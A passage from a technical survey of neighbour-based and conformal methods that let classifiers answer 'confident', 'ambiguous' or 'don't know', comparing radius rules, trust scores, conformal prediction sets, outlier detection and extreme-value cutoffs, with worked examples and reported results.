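Virani and colleagues therefore propose a weighted distance that undoes the stretching in each direction, so that one radius would work for all layers. Their printed formula does not always achieve this. For a layer that swaps the two numbers as well as tripling one and halving the other, it makes some distances three times too large. Weighting by the inverse of $W^TW$, where that inverse exists, gives the intended result for a layer without a ReLU. They consider the weighted distance too computationally demanding for large layers, and recommend Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which radii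 to try next.

### Embeddings from large pretrained models

The embedding can come from a model other than the base classifier. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested large models that other groups had trained on huge image collections. They used ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, as the familiar data and measured each test image's distance to its nearest neighbours in that set.

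The best model was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. When the cutoff was set to accept 95% of the familiar images, DINOv2 also accepted 29% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over four test sets. A model trained on images and their captions accepted 54%. On two other sets, whose images closely resemble ImageNet categories, the figures were 9% and 77%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that captions describe an image only as a whole, so a model that learns from them doesn't need to retain fine detail.

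Training DINOv2 further on the familiar data, which is the usual way to adapt such a model, made it worse on three of the four test sets. Zhao and colleagues got better results only after they divided the categories among specialised copies of the model's last block. Builders who don't use this method may do better to keep the original embedding.

Using a separate model to find the justification set makes it somewhat independent of the base classifier. If an x-ray classifier relies on how the patient is framed, a model that never trained on those x-rays may still place similar lungs together, so the neighbours' labels could contradict the prediction. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, since they used only distance and did not compare labels. A separate model also can't show how the base classifier processed the input, and 29% is still a large share of unfamiliar images to let through.

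### A fixed radius, the nearest examples and two hybrids

After choosing the distance, the builder needs a rule for which training examples count as neighbours. The builder can use every example within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, or the $k$ nearest examples, however far away they are.

In the nine-point example from the previous section, the base classifier predicts class 0 for an input of −6. The input's three nearest neighbours, at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, are all of class 0, so the answer is "confident" even though the closest is 7 units away. If the classifier instead used only neighbours within a radius of 0.5, it would find none and answer "don't know".

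Virani and colleagues also define two hybrids, H-1 and H-2. In the published version of their paper, H-1 uses the examples within the radius, or the $k$ nearest examples if there are none within it. H-2 merges the two neighbourhoods if at least one example lies within the radius, and otherwise leaves the support empty.

| Input | Predicted label | Radius 0.5 | 3 nearest | H-1 | H-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
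| −6 | 0 | don't know | confident | confident | don't know |
| 3.7 | 1 | confident | ambiguous | confident | ambiguous |
| 7.2 | 1 | don't know | ambiguous | don't know | ambiguous |
| 9 | 1 | don't know | ambiguous | ambiguous | don't know |

H-1 brings back the weakness of the nearest-neighbour rule far from all the data, where that weakness does most harm. H-2 is the most cautious of the four. In a single layer, it gives a confident answer only if the radius and the $k$ nearest examples would each give one, so it can't make a confident error that either of them would have avoided. On clean MNIST digits, its coverage was 50%, compared with 59% for the radius, 67% for the nearest neighbours and 70% for H-1. Confident accuracy was at least 99.7% for all four.

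The rules differ far more on inputs that someone has tampered with. On attacked digits, the nearest-neighbour rule and H-1 both gave confident answers for 22% of the images, nearly all of them wrong, while the fixed radius and H-2 gave almost no confident answers. A fixed radius or H-2 is therefore the better choice if unfamiliar or altered inputs are a concern.

### How a growing radius changes the answers

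For a single layer, two distances determine the answer at every radius. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the nearest training example with the predicted label, and $b$ the distance to the nearest example with any other label. The answer is

$$\begin{cases} \text{don't know} & \text{if } \varepsilon < a, \\ \text{confident} & \text{if } a \le \varepsilon < b, \\ \text{ambiguous} & \text{if } \varepsilon \ge a \text{ and } \varepsilon \ge b. \end{cases}$$

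Increasing the radius can add labels to the support but never removes one. As the radius grows, an input therefore goes from "don't know" to "ambiguous", passing through "confident" only if its nearest neighbour has the predicted label. The input 1.4 is confident for any radius from 0.1 up to 2.0. The input 7.2 is never confident, because the stray example at 7.0 is closer than any example of class 1. The input −6 becomes confident at a radius of 7 and stays confident until 9.4, so a fixed radius protects against far-off inputs only if it is small.

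Coverage is the share of inputs for which $\varepsilon$ falls between $a$ and $b$. It rises from zero as the radius grows and eventually falls back to zero. Virani and colleagues measured this on artificial two-dimensional data drawn from Gaussian distributions. With a standard deviation of 1.0, almost every input got "don't know" at a radius of 0.001 and "ambiguous" at a radius of 3.162.

They then varied how much the clouds overlapped. The best radius gave a coverage of about 1.00 when the standard deviation was 0.5, but only about 0.44 when it was 1.5. Tuning can't recover the difference, because most inputs in the overlap have examples of both labels close by. Some of the loss comes from the all-or-nothing rule, though. Where 95% of the points share a label, predicting that label is usually right, but a neighbourhood of 20 points will probably include at least one with a different label.

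Longer embeddings make the radius harder to set. Chen and Güttel (2022), in *Fast and exact fixed-radius neighbor search based on sorting*, scattered points evenly through cubes of different dimensions and counted how many lay within a given distance of one another. In 50 dimensions, raising the radius from 2.0 to 2.4 increased the share of points inside it from 0.017% to 2.6%, a factor of about 150. In two dimensions, a similar increase in radius would raise the share by less than half. A radius of 3.5 captured every point in 32 dimensions and practically none in 122. Real embeddings form clusters, so the change is probably less abrupt, but a radius that works in one layer can't be copied to a layer of a different size.

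### Why maximum coverage is a poor target

Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the highest coverage on held-out examples. They justify this by observing that accuracy on "confident" answers stayed high at every level of coverage, but that observation comes from artificial data with two classes.

Coverage counts a confident answer as a success even when it is wrong. In the layer comparison on clean MNIST digits, using only the last layer gave a coverage of 79% and a confident error rate of 1.1%, while using two layers gave 59% and 0.2%. A tuning program that maximises only coverage would therefore select the last layer alone, which makes six times as many confident errors.

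The held-out examples also come from the same source as the training data, so the target doesn't penalise a radius that accepts unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that class 0 has closely spaced examples between −1 and 1, class 1 has them between 99 and 101, and the classifier divides the two at 50. Radii of 2 and 90 both give full coverage, but an input of −80 gets "don't know" with a radius of 2 and a confident "class 0" with a radius of 90. The better the classes separate, the wider the range of radii that look equally good, so tuning gives the least guidance about unfamiliar inputs on easy tasks.

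A builder can correct much of this with little effort. If several radii give nearly the same coverage, the smallest is the safest against unfamiliar inputs. The builder can also set a maximum confident error rate and look for the highest coverage below it, using held-out data that includes some deliberately unfamiliar inputs. Calibration can provide a statistical guarantee for such a cutoff.

### Mislabelled training examples

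Because a support ignores how often each label occurs, it is very sensitive to mistakes in the training labels. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong at random, and that all $k$ neighbours of an input truly belong to its class. The probability that all of them still have the correct label is $0.98^k$, which is 0.82 for 10 neighbours and 0.36 for 50. With $k = 50$, nearly two thirds of the inputs that should get a confident answer get an ambiguous one. Bhushan and colleagues used both of these neighbourhood sizes, 10 for MNIST and 50 for traffic signs.

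A fixed radius is most likely to include a wrongly labelled example where training examples are densest, which is where the evidence ought to be strongest. If 500 examples lie within the radius, the chance that none has a wrong label is about 1 in 24,000. Collecting more data makes this problem worse unless the builder also shrinks the radius.

Random labelling mistakes mostly reduce coverage, because a confident error requires every neighbour to have the same wrong label. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the people who labelled the data always marked one kind of malignant tumour as benign, the classifier learns the mistake, all the neighbours have the same wrong label, and the classifier confidently classes such a tumour as benign.

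### Uneven density and rare classes

A single radius can be too small in one region and too large in another. In the nine-point example, a radius of 0.5 was slightly too small for the gap around 2.55. Using a fixed number of neighbours adapts to such gaps, because the search extends until it finds enough examples. However, scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors*, the guide to the software library that Virani and colleagues used, suggests that a radius can be the better choice for unevenly spread data, because an input in a sparse region is then compared with fewer examples rather than with distant ones. The guide adds that a radius becomes less effective in high dimensions.

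Both rules work poorly for rare classes. A medical classifier might have 10,000 examples of a common disease and 20 of a rare one. With $k = 50$, every neighbourhood contains at least 30 examples of the common disease, so the classifier can never answer "confident" when it predicts the rare one. With a fixed radius it can, but the 20 examples are likely to lie far apart, and a neighbourhood with a radius that suits the common disease will often contain none of them.

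Tuning on held-out data with the same proportions won't reveal the failure, because the rare disease accounts for only 0.2% of the inputs and losing all of them barely changes coverage. Builders should therefore measure coverage for each class, and they could also choose a separate radius for each predicted label. Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal neighbourhood size may differ between classes and suggest training the embedding so that every class spreads out similarly.

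### Search time and approximate search

Virani and colleagues claim in their preprint that searching a ball tree takes logarithmic time "even in higher dimensions", but they limit this claim to "moderately high dimensions" in the published version.

A ball tree saves time only when the program can skip whole balls. Otherwise the program has to look inside them and often go back to search other branches. In the worst case it visits the entire tree, as *Quantitative Comparison of Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms* (2023) notes. The search gets closer to this worst case in high dimensions. *Exact and/or Fast Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains that the nearest and furthest examples are then at almost the same distance, so the program can rule out hardly any branches.

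Chen and Güttel timed the same library's ball tree, so their results allow a direct test. They searched two collections of image descriptors with 128 numbers each, one of 25,000 examples and the other of 100,000. Search time would rise by about 14% if it grew with the logarithm of the collection's size, and fourfold if it grew in proportion to the size. At the smallest radius, where a search in the larger collection returned only about 27 neighbours, it rose roughly threefold, from 13 to 35 milliseconds, which is much closer to proportional growth.

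The tree was also slower than a well-programmed comparison with every stored example. On 25,000 clothing images of 784 pixels, the full comparison took 44 milliseconds and the ball tree took 111. On a million examples with 960 numbers each, the times were 0.86 and 2.2 seconds. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) found trees slower than a full comparison on a dataset with only 23 features, and the library's automatic setting does not use trees above 15 dimensions. The claim that search time is logarithmic therefore does not hold in general for high-dimensional data, but there are exceptions. Data with a simple underlying structure can suit a tree even when each example has many numbers, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports one high-dimensional dataset where the ball tree was faster.

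Faster exact methods make this less important. Chen and Güttel sort the stored examples along the direction in which they vary most. An example whose position along that direction differs from the input's by more than the radius can't be a neighbour, so the program compares the input only with the rest. Their method finds the same neighbours as the ball tree and was about 6 to 14 times faster on real data. On the clothing images it took about 10 milliseconds.

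Approximate search is faster still, but it sometimes misses a neighbour. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* tested a program called Annoy, which matched the accuracy of exact search in about a quarter of the time. But that test used majority voting, where one missing neighbour rarely changes the result. In a justification set, the missing neighbour may be the only one with a different label. If a search finds each neighbour 95% of the time, it will miss such a neighbour in 5% of cases, and the classifier will answer "confident" when it should answer "ambiguous".

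Chen and Güttel add that the open-source approximate programs they knew of in 2022 could find the $k$ nearest examples but not all those within a radius. A builder can ask for a large $k$ and discard the examples outside the radius, which works as long as fewer than $k$ examples lie inside it. In a denser region the program returns only the closest $k$, so the support omits any examples with conflicting labels near the edge of the neighbourhood.

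## Replacing all-or-nothing support with calibrated prediction sets

A support records only which labels occur near an input, so a single stray neighbour can turn a confident answer into an ambiguous one. The basic scheme also has no guaranteed error rate, so a developer has to test it to learn how often confident answers are wrong. Other methods measure how strong the evidence is for each label, and some also use held-out examples to choose a cutoff with a known error rate.

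### Two scores from 2018

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) first remove the fraction of each class's training examples that lie furthest from the rest of the class. They then define an input's trust score as $b/a$, where $a$ is the distance from the input to the nearest remaining example with the predicted label and $b$ is the distance to the nearest one with any other label.

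In the nine-point example, the input 7.2 has the predicted label 1. It lies 0.2 from the stray class 0 example at 7.0 and 2.2 from the nearest class 1 example, so its trust score is 0.09. Filtering out the most isolated fifth of class 0 removes the stray example and raises the score to 1.9. This is an improvement if the example was mislabelled, but if it belonged to a second class 0 cluster, the filter has removed the only evidence of that cluster.

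The ratio also doesn't show how far an input is from the examples. As an input moves away from them, both distances grow and their ratio approaches 1. With the stray example removed, an input of 1,000 scores about 1.002, while an input of 3.25, halfway between the closest examples of the two classes, scores exactly 1. The trust score is therefore almost the same for missing data as for conflicting data.

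Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the classes, a high enough trust score means the classifier agrees with the best possible one, which always picks the most probable label. Even that classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. On five small standard datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. On images it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call their CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

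*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) counts neighbours instead of comparing distances. It finds the 75 training examples nearest to the input in each layer. For each candidate label, it then counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label. If a network has four layers, and 297 of the 300 neighbours are 3s and the rest are 8s, the count against "3" is 3 and the count against "8" is 297.

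To judge whether a count of 3 is high, the program counts the neighbours that disagree with the true label of each of 750 held-out examples. If 30% of these examples have a count of at least 3, a count of 3 has a p-value of 0.30. The program predicts the label with the largest p-value, and Papernot and McDaniel call that p-value the prediction's credibility. Three stray neighbours out of 300 therefore lower the credibility only somewhat.

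The method hardly changed accuracy. A digit classifier got 99.1% of test images right with it and 99.2% without it. On images of letters, which the classifier had never trained on, average credibility was 6%, while the average softmax probability was 33%. For a house-number classifier given photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 15% and 52%.

However, the count ignores distance. If an input is far from its neighbours but they all share a label, the count against that label is zero and its credibility is 100%. The p-values also pool the held-out examples of all classes. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to a difficult class whose neighbours usually have other labels. A cutoff of 0.05 could rule out the true label for all these inputs, and the overall error rate would still be only 5%.

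### A p-value for each label

Papernot and McDaniel took their p-values from conformal prediction, a method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book. One version of the method avoids the pooling problem by comparing an input with held-out examples of one class at a time.

The developer first chooses a strangeness score $s(x, y)$, which measures how unusual input $x$ would be as a member of class $y$. It could be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example of class $y$, or the number of neighbours with other labels. The program computes this score for $n_y$ held-out examples of class $y$. For a new input, the p-value of label $y$ is

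$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out examples of class } y \text{ at least as strange as } x}{n_y + 1}.$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new input itself. If a class has 99 held-out examples and 39 of them are at least as strange as the new input, the p-value is 40/100, or 0.40. The prediction set $C(x)$ contains every label whose p-value is above a cutoff, say 0.05.

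This set can replace the justification set in the rule for assigning answers. The table gives three cases for a classifier that predicts "dog".

| p-value of "dog" | p-value of "wolf" | p-value of "fox" | Prediction set | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | {dog} | confident |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 | {dog, wolf} | ambiguous |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | empty | don't know |

In the last case, the input would be unusual for a dog, a fox or a wolf. The p-values can all be low because they don't have to add up to one. If we rescaled them so that they did, "wolf" would get 50% and we could no longer tell from the values that the input was unfamiliar.

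### What the 5% limits

A familiar input gets an empty set at most 5% of the time. To prove this, suppose that the true label of a new input is $y$, and that the input comes from the same source as the held-out examples of class $y$. Rank all $n_y + 1$ of them by strangeness. Nothing distinguishes the new input from the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank. Its p-value for $y$ is 0.05 or less only if it is among the strangest 5%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. An empty set leaves out every label, including the true one, so

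$$P(C(x) = \varnothing) \;\le\; P(y \notin C(x)) \;=\; P(p_y(x) \le 0.05) \;\le\; 0.05.$$

The same argument limits the confident error rate. A confident wrong answer means that the set contains only a wrong label, so the true label is missing, which happens for at most 5% of familiar inputs. Confident accuracy has no such limit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs lose their true label, that only 200 inputs get a confident answer, and that 40 of the 50 are among those. The guarantee holds, yet only 80% of the confident answers are right. (Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of inputs that get a confident answer.)

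The 5% is an average over all the held-out samples a developer might have drawn. With 99 held-out examples in a class, the actual rate for any one system is typically about two percentage points above or below 5%.

The proof holds for any strangeness score, even a useless one. If the score were a random number, each label would enter the set 95% of the time, and nearly every answer would be ambiguous. So calibration sets the error rate, and the quality of the score determines how many answers are confident.

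Rare classes cause a problem here as well. If a class has only 18 held-out examples, its smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so a cutoff of 0.05 can never exclude it. A rare disease with so few examples would be in every patient's prediction set, so no patient with a different predicted disease could get a confident answer, and no input could get an empty set. A lower cutoff of 0.001 needs at least 999 held-out examples per class.

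Wrong labels do less damage than in the basic scheme. Suppose 2% of the held-out tumours labelled "benign" are really malignant and look very strange as benign ones. They take up two of the five percentage points below the cutoff, so only about 3% of the truly benign tumours lose their label, and the sets become slightly larger than necessary. With the same share of wrong labels, a support built from 50 neighbours would lose nearly two thirds of its confident answers. This comparison assumes a strangeness score that a few mislabelled training examples barely affect, such as an average over several neighbours.

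There is no comparable limit for unfamiliar inputs, because the proof ranks an input among held-out examples of its own class and an unfamiliar input may not belong to any class. The answer for such an input depends entirely on the strangeness score. For example, the tumour at position 10 on the line through the two clouds lies far beyond the malignant cloud. If strangeness is one minus the softmax probability, this tumour is less strange than practically every held-out malignant tumour, so the p-value of "malignant" is close to 1 and the answer is confident. If strangeness is the distance to the nearest training example of the class, both p-values are as low as they can be and the prediction set is empty. Both scores satisfy the 5% guarantee for familiar tumours.

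### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, use the test inputs themselves to find a score that exposes outliers. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), needs a batch of test inputs but not their labels. For each class, it trains a classifier to separate that class's training examples from the batch. The resulting score estimates

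$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

where $f_k$ is the density of class $k$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ is the density of the batch. A low value counts as strange. Suppose that a group of outliers in the batch has a test density of 0.2 in a region where every class has a density of 0.001 or less. Then $v_k$ is at most 0.005 for every class, and the inputs there are likely to get empty sets. The program trains on one half of the data and computes p-values on the other, which keeps the 5% guarantee intact.

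Guan and Tibshirani tested this on artificial inputs with ten measurements each. The two classes differed only in the first measurement. A third of the test inputs were outliers, which resembled the first class except in the second measurement. They compared BCOPS with two other scores, the density of the class alone and the ratio of that density to the density of all the training data. An ordinary classifier estimates this ratio.

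| Score | Outliers with an empty set | Familiar inputs with only the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the class | 46% | 57% |
| Density relative to training data | 20% | 94% |
| Density relative to test inputs (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% |

With all three scores, the sets contained the true label for 94% to 97% of familiar inputs, close to the target of 95%, but they caught between 20% and 84% of outliers, depending on the score. The second score did worst on outliers because the second measurement doesn't help separate the two training classes, so training doesn't push a classifier to use it. The class density uses all ten measurements equally and loses the contrast between the classes.

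A larger test used records of computer network connections. The training data contained normal traffic and two kinds of attack, and about 3.5% of the test data were attacks of other kinds. An ordinary random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, labelled 99.999% of the familiar connections correctly but labelled more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS labelled 99.941% of the familiar connections correctly and returned an empty set for 97.3% of the new attacks.

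Guan and Tibshirani can also estimate what share of outliers their method catches without knowing which inputs are outliers. Their program estimates how much of the batch each known class accounts for. Suppose this leaves 100 of 1,000 inputs unexplained, and 2% of familiar inputs normally get an empty set. The 900 familiar inputs should then produce about 18 empty sets. If there are 98 empty sets in total, the other 80 must be outliers, so the method catches about 80% of the 100 outliers. The estimate assumes that outliers don't occur where a known class is dense.

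BCOPS needs outliers to be common enough in the batch for a classifier to learn what sets them apart. Guan and Tibshirani leave the case of a single new input to future work. They also assume that each known class looks the same in the test data as in training, though its share may change. If a hospital replaces its scanner, every image may differ from the training data, and familiar diseases could then get empty sets far more than 5% of the time.

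### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on errors for any test inputs, including ones an attacker has chosen. Their method also needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs and assumes that the correct labels follow a rule from a known family.

The program starts with a rule that fits the training data. It then searches the family for another rule that also fits the data but labels many of the test inputs differently. If it finds one, it withholds a label wherever the two rules disagree, and it repeats the search until no such rule remains. The correct rule also fits the training data, so at the end it can't disagree with the chosen rule on many of the remaining inputs, which keeps errors low. Inputs from the same source as the training data rarely lose their label, because rules that agree on a large training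 sample usually agree on new inputs from that source.

The choice of family greatly affects how often the program abstains. In the nine-point example without the stray point at 7.0, suppose many test inputs lie near 9. If the family contains only single cutoffs, any cutoff between 3.1 and 3.4 fits the data, and all of them put 9 in class 1, so the program labels it. If the family contains intervals, with class 1 inside and class 0 outside, an interval that ends at 6 fits as well as one that ends at 10, so the program abstains near 9.

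The limits on errors and on needless abstentions shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures the complexity of the family. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this is 1%, before constants and logarithmic factors. For a large neural network, $d$ usually exceeds $n$ and the limits are useless. The theory also assumes that every input has a correct label, so it doesn't cover a dog-breed classifier that is given a photo of a cat.

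Searching for a rival is also difficult because it requires a learning algorithm that can handle noisy labels. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that an algorithm that can handle noise in only one of the two classes is enough. This makes the guarantee easier to achieve for some families of rules but does not remove the dependence on $d$.

### A separate entry for new labels

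An empty set suggests that an input is new only indirectly, by ruling out every known label. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead add an explicit "joker" entry to the set, which stands for every label that has not yet occurred. Their main application is face recognition, where new people keep appearing. Without a joker, a set can't contain the right name for someone new. If half of the test photographs show new people, the sets contain the right name at most half the time, even when the target is 90%.

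The method uses the labels that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next label will be new. Suppose that 300 of 2,000 photographs show a person who appears in no other photograph. If the photographs came in random order, the last one had a 15% chance of being among those 300, and so of showing someone new. The next photograph has about the same chance of showing someone new. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. Xie and colleagues turn it into a p-value and refine it by comparing the new photograph with those 300. If it looks less like a one-off than any of them, the person has probably appeared before.

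The program leaves out the joker if there is enough evidence that the label is known, and returns the joker alone if there is enough evidence that it is new. Otherwise it returns the joker together with the plausible known labels. A set of two names means that the photograph is ambiguous. A set with one name and the joker means that the photograph shows either that person or a stranger. None of the three answers expresses this last case, although it is natural for a blurred photograph.

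Xie and colleagues tested the method, with a target of 80%, on photographs of 2,000 celebrities. The sets met the target for every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000 photographs, while standard conformal sets fell short when the sample was small. In their experiments on artificial data, however, automatic tuning never let the program discard all the known labels and return only the joker, so the method never showed that a label was definitely new, only that it might be.

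The guarantee holds only if new labels keep arriving as they did before and the developer fixes in advance how to divide the permitted error between the program's decisions. For example, it covers an unknown face at the usual door but not a broken camera or a deliberate attack. Xie and colleagues offer a weaker justification for the tuned version that performed best, based partly on very large samples and partly on experiments.

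### Extreme-value cutoffs on distance

A developer who wants to reject inputs that are too far from their predicted class needs to know how far away a genuine member can be. Held-out examples are a poor guide to very rare distances. If a class has 500 examples, for instance, the developer can't use them to locate a cutoff that only one genuine member in 10,000 would exceed.

Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, estimate such cutoffs with extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict rare floods and waves. Under mild conditions, the largest values from very different distributions follow the same small family of curves. For each class, the method measures how far each training example is from its neighbours in the same class and fits a curve to the distances above a threshold $t$. The chance that such a distance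 exceeds $t$ by more than $z$ is

$$P(Z - t > z \mid Z > t) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. When $\xi$ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-z/\sigma}$. Suppose that 10% of a class's distances exceed 0.5, and that $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $\xi$ is 0. One in 1,000 of those exceeds $0.5 + 0.05 \ln 1000$, or about 0.85, which is one in 10,000 overall. A new input is rejected by this rule if it lies further than the cutoff from the training examples of its predicted class.

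The results are modest. On ImageNet photographs, the method ranked second of five, behind the plain distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. On unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training classes, a softmax threshold beat both. Atienza and colleagues suggest that the method is limited by fitting each curve to a single class, which has roughly 10 to 100 times fewer examples than the whole training set. The method held up better than the plain distance when they kept only a small part of the training data.

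They also prove a form of protection against attacks. Suppose a change to the input moves the embedding by at most $K$ times the size of that change. To change the label without causing a rejection, an attacker must move the embedding from one class to within the cutoff of another. If two classes are 0.8 apart, the cutoff is 0.3 and $K$ is 50, the input must change by at least $(0.8 - 0.3)/50$, or 0.01. The guarantee is probabilistic because the distances between classes are estimates. A large $K$ makes the protected range tiny, and there is no protection if the classes are closer than the cutoff.

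This cutoff detects missing data but not conflicting data. A tumour in the overlap between the clouds is close to examples of its predicted class, so it passes the cutoff. To get all three answers, a developer would have to combine the cutoff with a check of the labels.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude in language models

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds evidence from the training data into the output probabilities themselves. The method applies to a language model that classifies text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive. The language model stays unchanged, and a small added network turns its internal state into an embedding and a score for each label. Schmaltz then replaces softmax with

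$$p_i = \frac{(2 + q)^{\,d\, z_i}}{\sum_c (2 + q)^{\,d\, z_c}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the score, or "magnitude", of label $i$. The similarity $q$ is the number of training examples, counted outward from the one nearest the input, before the first that lacks the predicted label or that the network misclassifies. The distance term $d$ compares the input's distance to its nearest training example with the same distance for held-out examples. It ranges from 1 for a very close match to 0 when the input's distance is greater than that of every held-out example.

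Scores of 2 and 0 give a softmax probability of 0.88. With $d = 0.9$ and 100 matching neighbours, the new formula gives 0.9998. A neighbour with a different label lowers this probability less the further away it is. If it is the third-nearest, $q$ is 2 and the probability is 0.92. If it is the nearest, $q$ is 0 and the probability is 0.78. When $d$ is 0, both labels get 0.5 whatever the scores are.

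The program uses held-out examples to find a region, defined mainly by a minimum similarity, in which at least 95% of the examples of each class get a probability of 0.95 or more for their true label. It rejects any prediction outside that region, even one with a probability above 0.95. If no such region exists, it rejects everything.

Schmaltz compared this method with others on top of Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. The comparison included a softmax threshold of 0.95 and a standard conformal method that answers only when its prediction set has one label. Both use a small added network of the same design. The network trained on film reviews also classified social media posts, and another, trained on simple factual statements, classified statements written by a language model.

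| Test data | Method | Coverage | Confident accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | softmax threshold | 84% | 99% |
| Film reviews | conformal sets | 90% | 98% |
| Film reviews | Schmaltz's method | 68% | 99% |
| Social media posts | softmax threshold | 9% | 85% |
| Social media posts | conformal sets | 32% | 68% |
| Social media posts | Schmaltz's method | 1% | 100% |
| Written statements | softmax threshold | 41% | 87% |
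| Written statements | conformal sets | 52% | 79% |
| Written statements | Schmaltz's method | 12% | 100% |

The conformal sets became less reliable when the assumption behind the proof failed. They were meant to contain the true label 95% of the time. Of the sets with a single label, 98% were right on film reviews, but only 68% were right on social media posts. Schmaltz's method avoided these errors mostly by leaving inputs unclassified. It accepted about 50 of 4,750 posts and about 30 of 245 statements, so the two figures of 100% are based on few cases. With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger language model, it found no reliable region for the statements at a target of 95% and rejected all of them.

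The language model could have classified many of the rejected posts correctly. Without the added network and with a plain softmax threshold, Phi-3.5 answered 96% of the posts and got 78% of those right. On the familiar film reviews, Schmaltz's method also had 16 percentage points lower coverage than the softmax threshold, at the same accuracy. The method suits tasks where a wrong answer is much worse than a referral to a person.

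The formula combines three quantities into one probability, so a developer can't tell why a value is low without also reporting $q$ and $d$. If $d$ is near 0, the input is far from all the training examples. If $d$ is high but $q$ is 0, there are training examples nearby, but the nearest one has a different label or the network misclassifies it. Schmaltz also points out that developers can add new labelled examples to the stored ones without retraining, which changes the probabilities but never the predicted label.

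## Testing the scheme under noise and deliberate attack

Random noise and a deliberate attack can change an input by the same amount but have very different effects. Suppose a network adds up the 784 pixels of a digit image, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If a fault shifts every pixel up or down by 0.2 at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.28. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each shift so that all the shifts push the sum the same way, changing it by 7.84, or 28 times as much.

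Researchers call an input altered like this an adversarial example. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, mention an object detector that mistakes a stickered stop sign for a speed limit sign. They argue that in many applications a classifier under attack only has to avoid giving the wrong label, even if it can't find the right one. A car that can't identify an object can stop or ask a person to take over.

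### One confusion matrix for each kind of answer

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each predicted label occurs with each true label. Virani and colleagues use three of them, one for each kind of answer, and call the result an augmented confusion matrix. For the 1,000 tumours from the first section, it might look like this:

| Answer | Predicted label | Truly benign | Truly malignant |
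|---|---|---|---|
| confident | benign | 440 | 8 |
| confident | malignant | 6 | 246 |
| ambiguous | benign | 80 | 40 |
| ambiguous | malignant | 30 | 50 |
| don't know | benign | 40 | 20 |
| don't know | malignant | 15 | 25 |

The first two rows give the coverage of 70% and the confident accuracy of 98%. Of the 14 confident errors, 8 are malignant tumours that the classifier called benign, which is the more dangerous mistake. In the other four rows, the predicted label is right for 195 of 300 tumours, or 65%. If that figure were also 98%, the classifier would have withheld 300 answers without removing any more errors than it would by abstaining at random.

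For their main experiments, Virani and colleagues report only three figures from this matrix: coverage, accuracy on confident answers, and accuracy on all other answers. The last figure combines the ambiguous and don't-know answers, so the results don't show which of the two a disturbed input received.

### Six datasets and a matched baseline

The six datasets range from four measurements of a flower to small colour photographs.

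| Data | What the classifier predicts | Numbers per input | Labels | Accuracy of base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Stability | whether a power grid is stable | 13 | 2 | 93.7% |
| Iris | species of iris | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| Italy Power Demand | time of year, from a day's demand | 24 | 2 | 95.4% |
| Synthetic Control | type of artificial time series | 60 | 6 | 99.0% |
| MNIST | handwritten digit | 784 | 10 | 96.0% |
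| Traffic signs | group of signs | 3,072 | 8 | 97.4% |

The base classifiers are small. For the digits and the power grid, the network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. The largest test uses 12,630 photographs of traffic signs. The Iris test set probably contains only 45 flowers, since its coverage figures are all multiples of 1/45.

Virani and colleagues tested each classifier on clean inputs and on inputs with either Gaussian noise or somewhat wider uniform noise. For the first three datasets, they also used a third kind of noise, which can shift a number by up to half its range. For the other three, they used an attack called the Basic Iterative Method, which alters an input in small steps, each calculated to increase the classifier's error, without changing any number by more than a fixed limit. The limit was 0.2 for the digits and the time series and 0.05 for the traffic signs.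 Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

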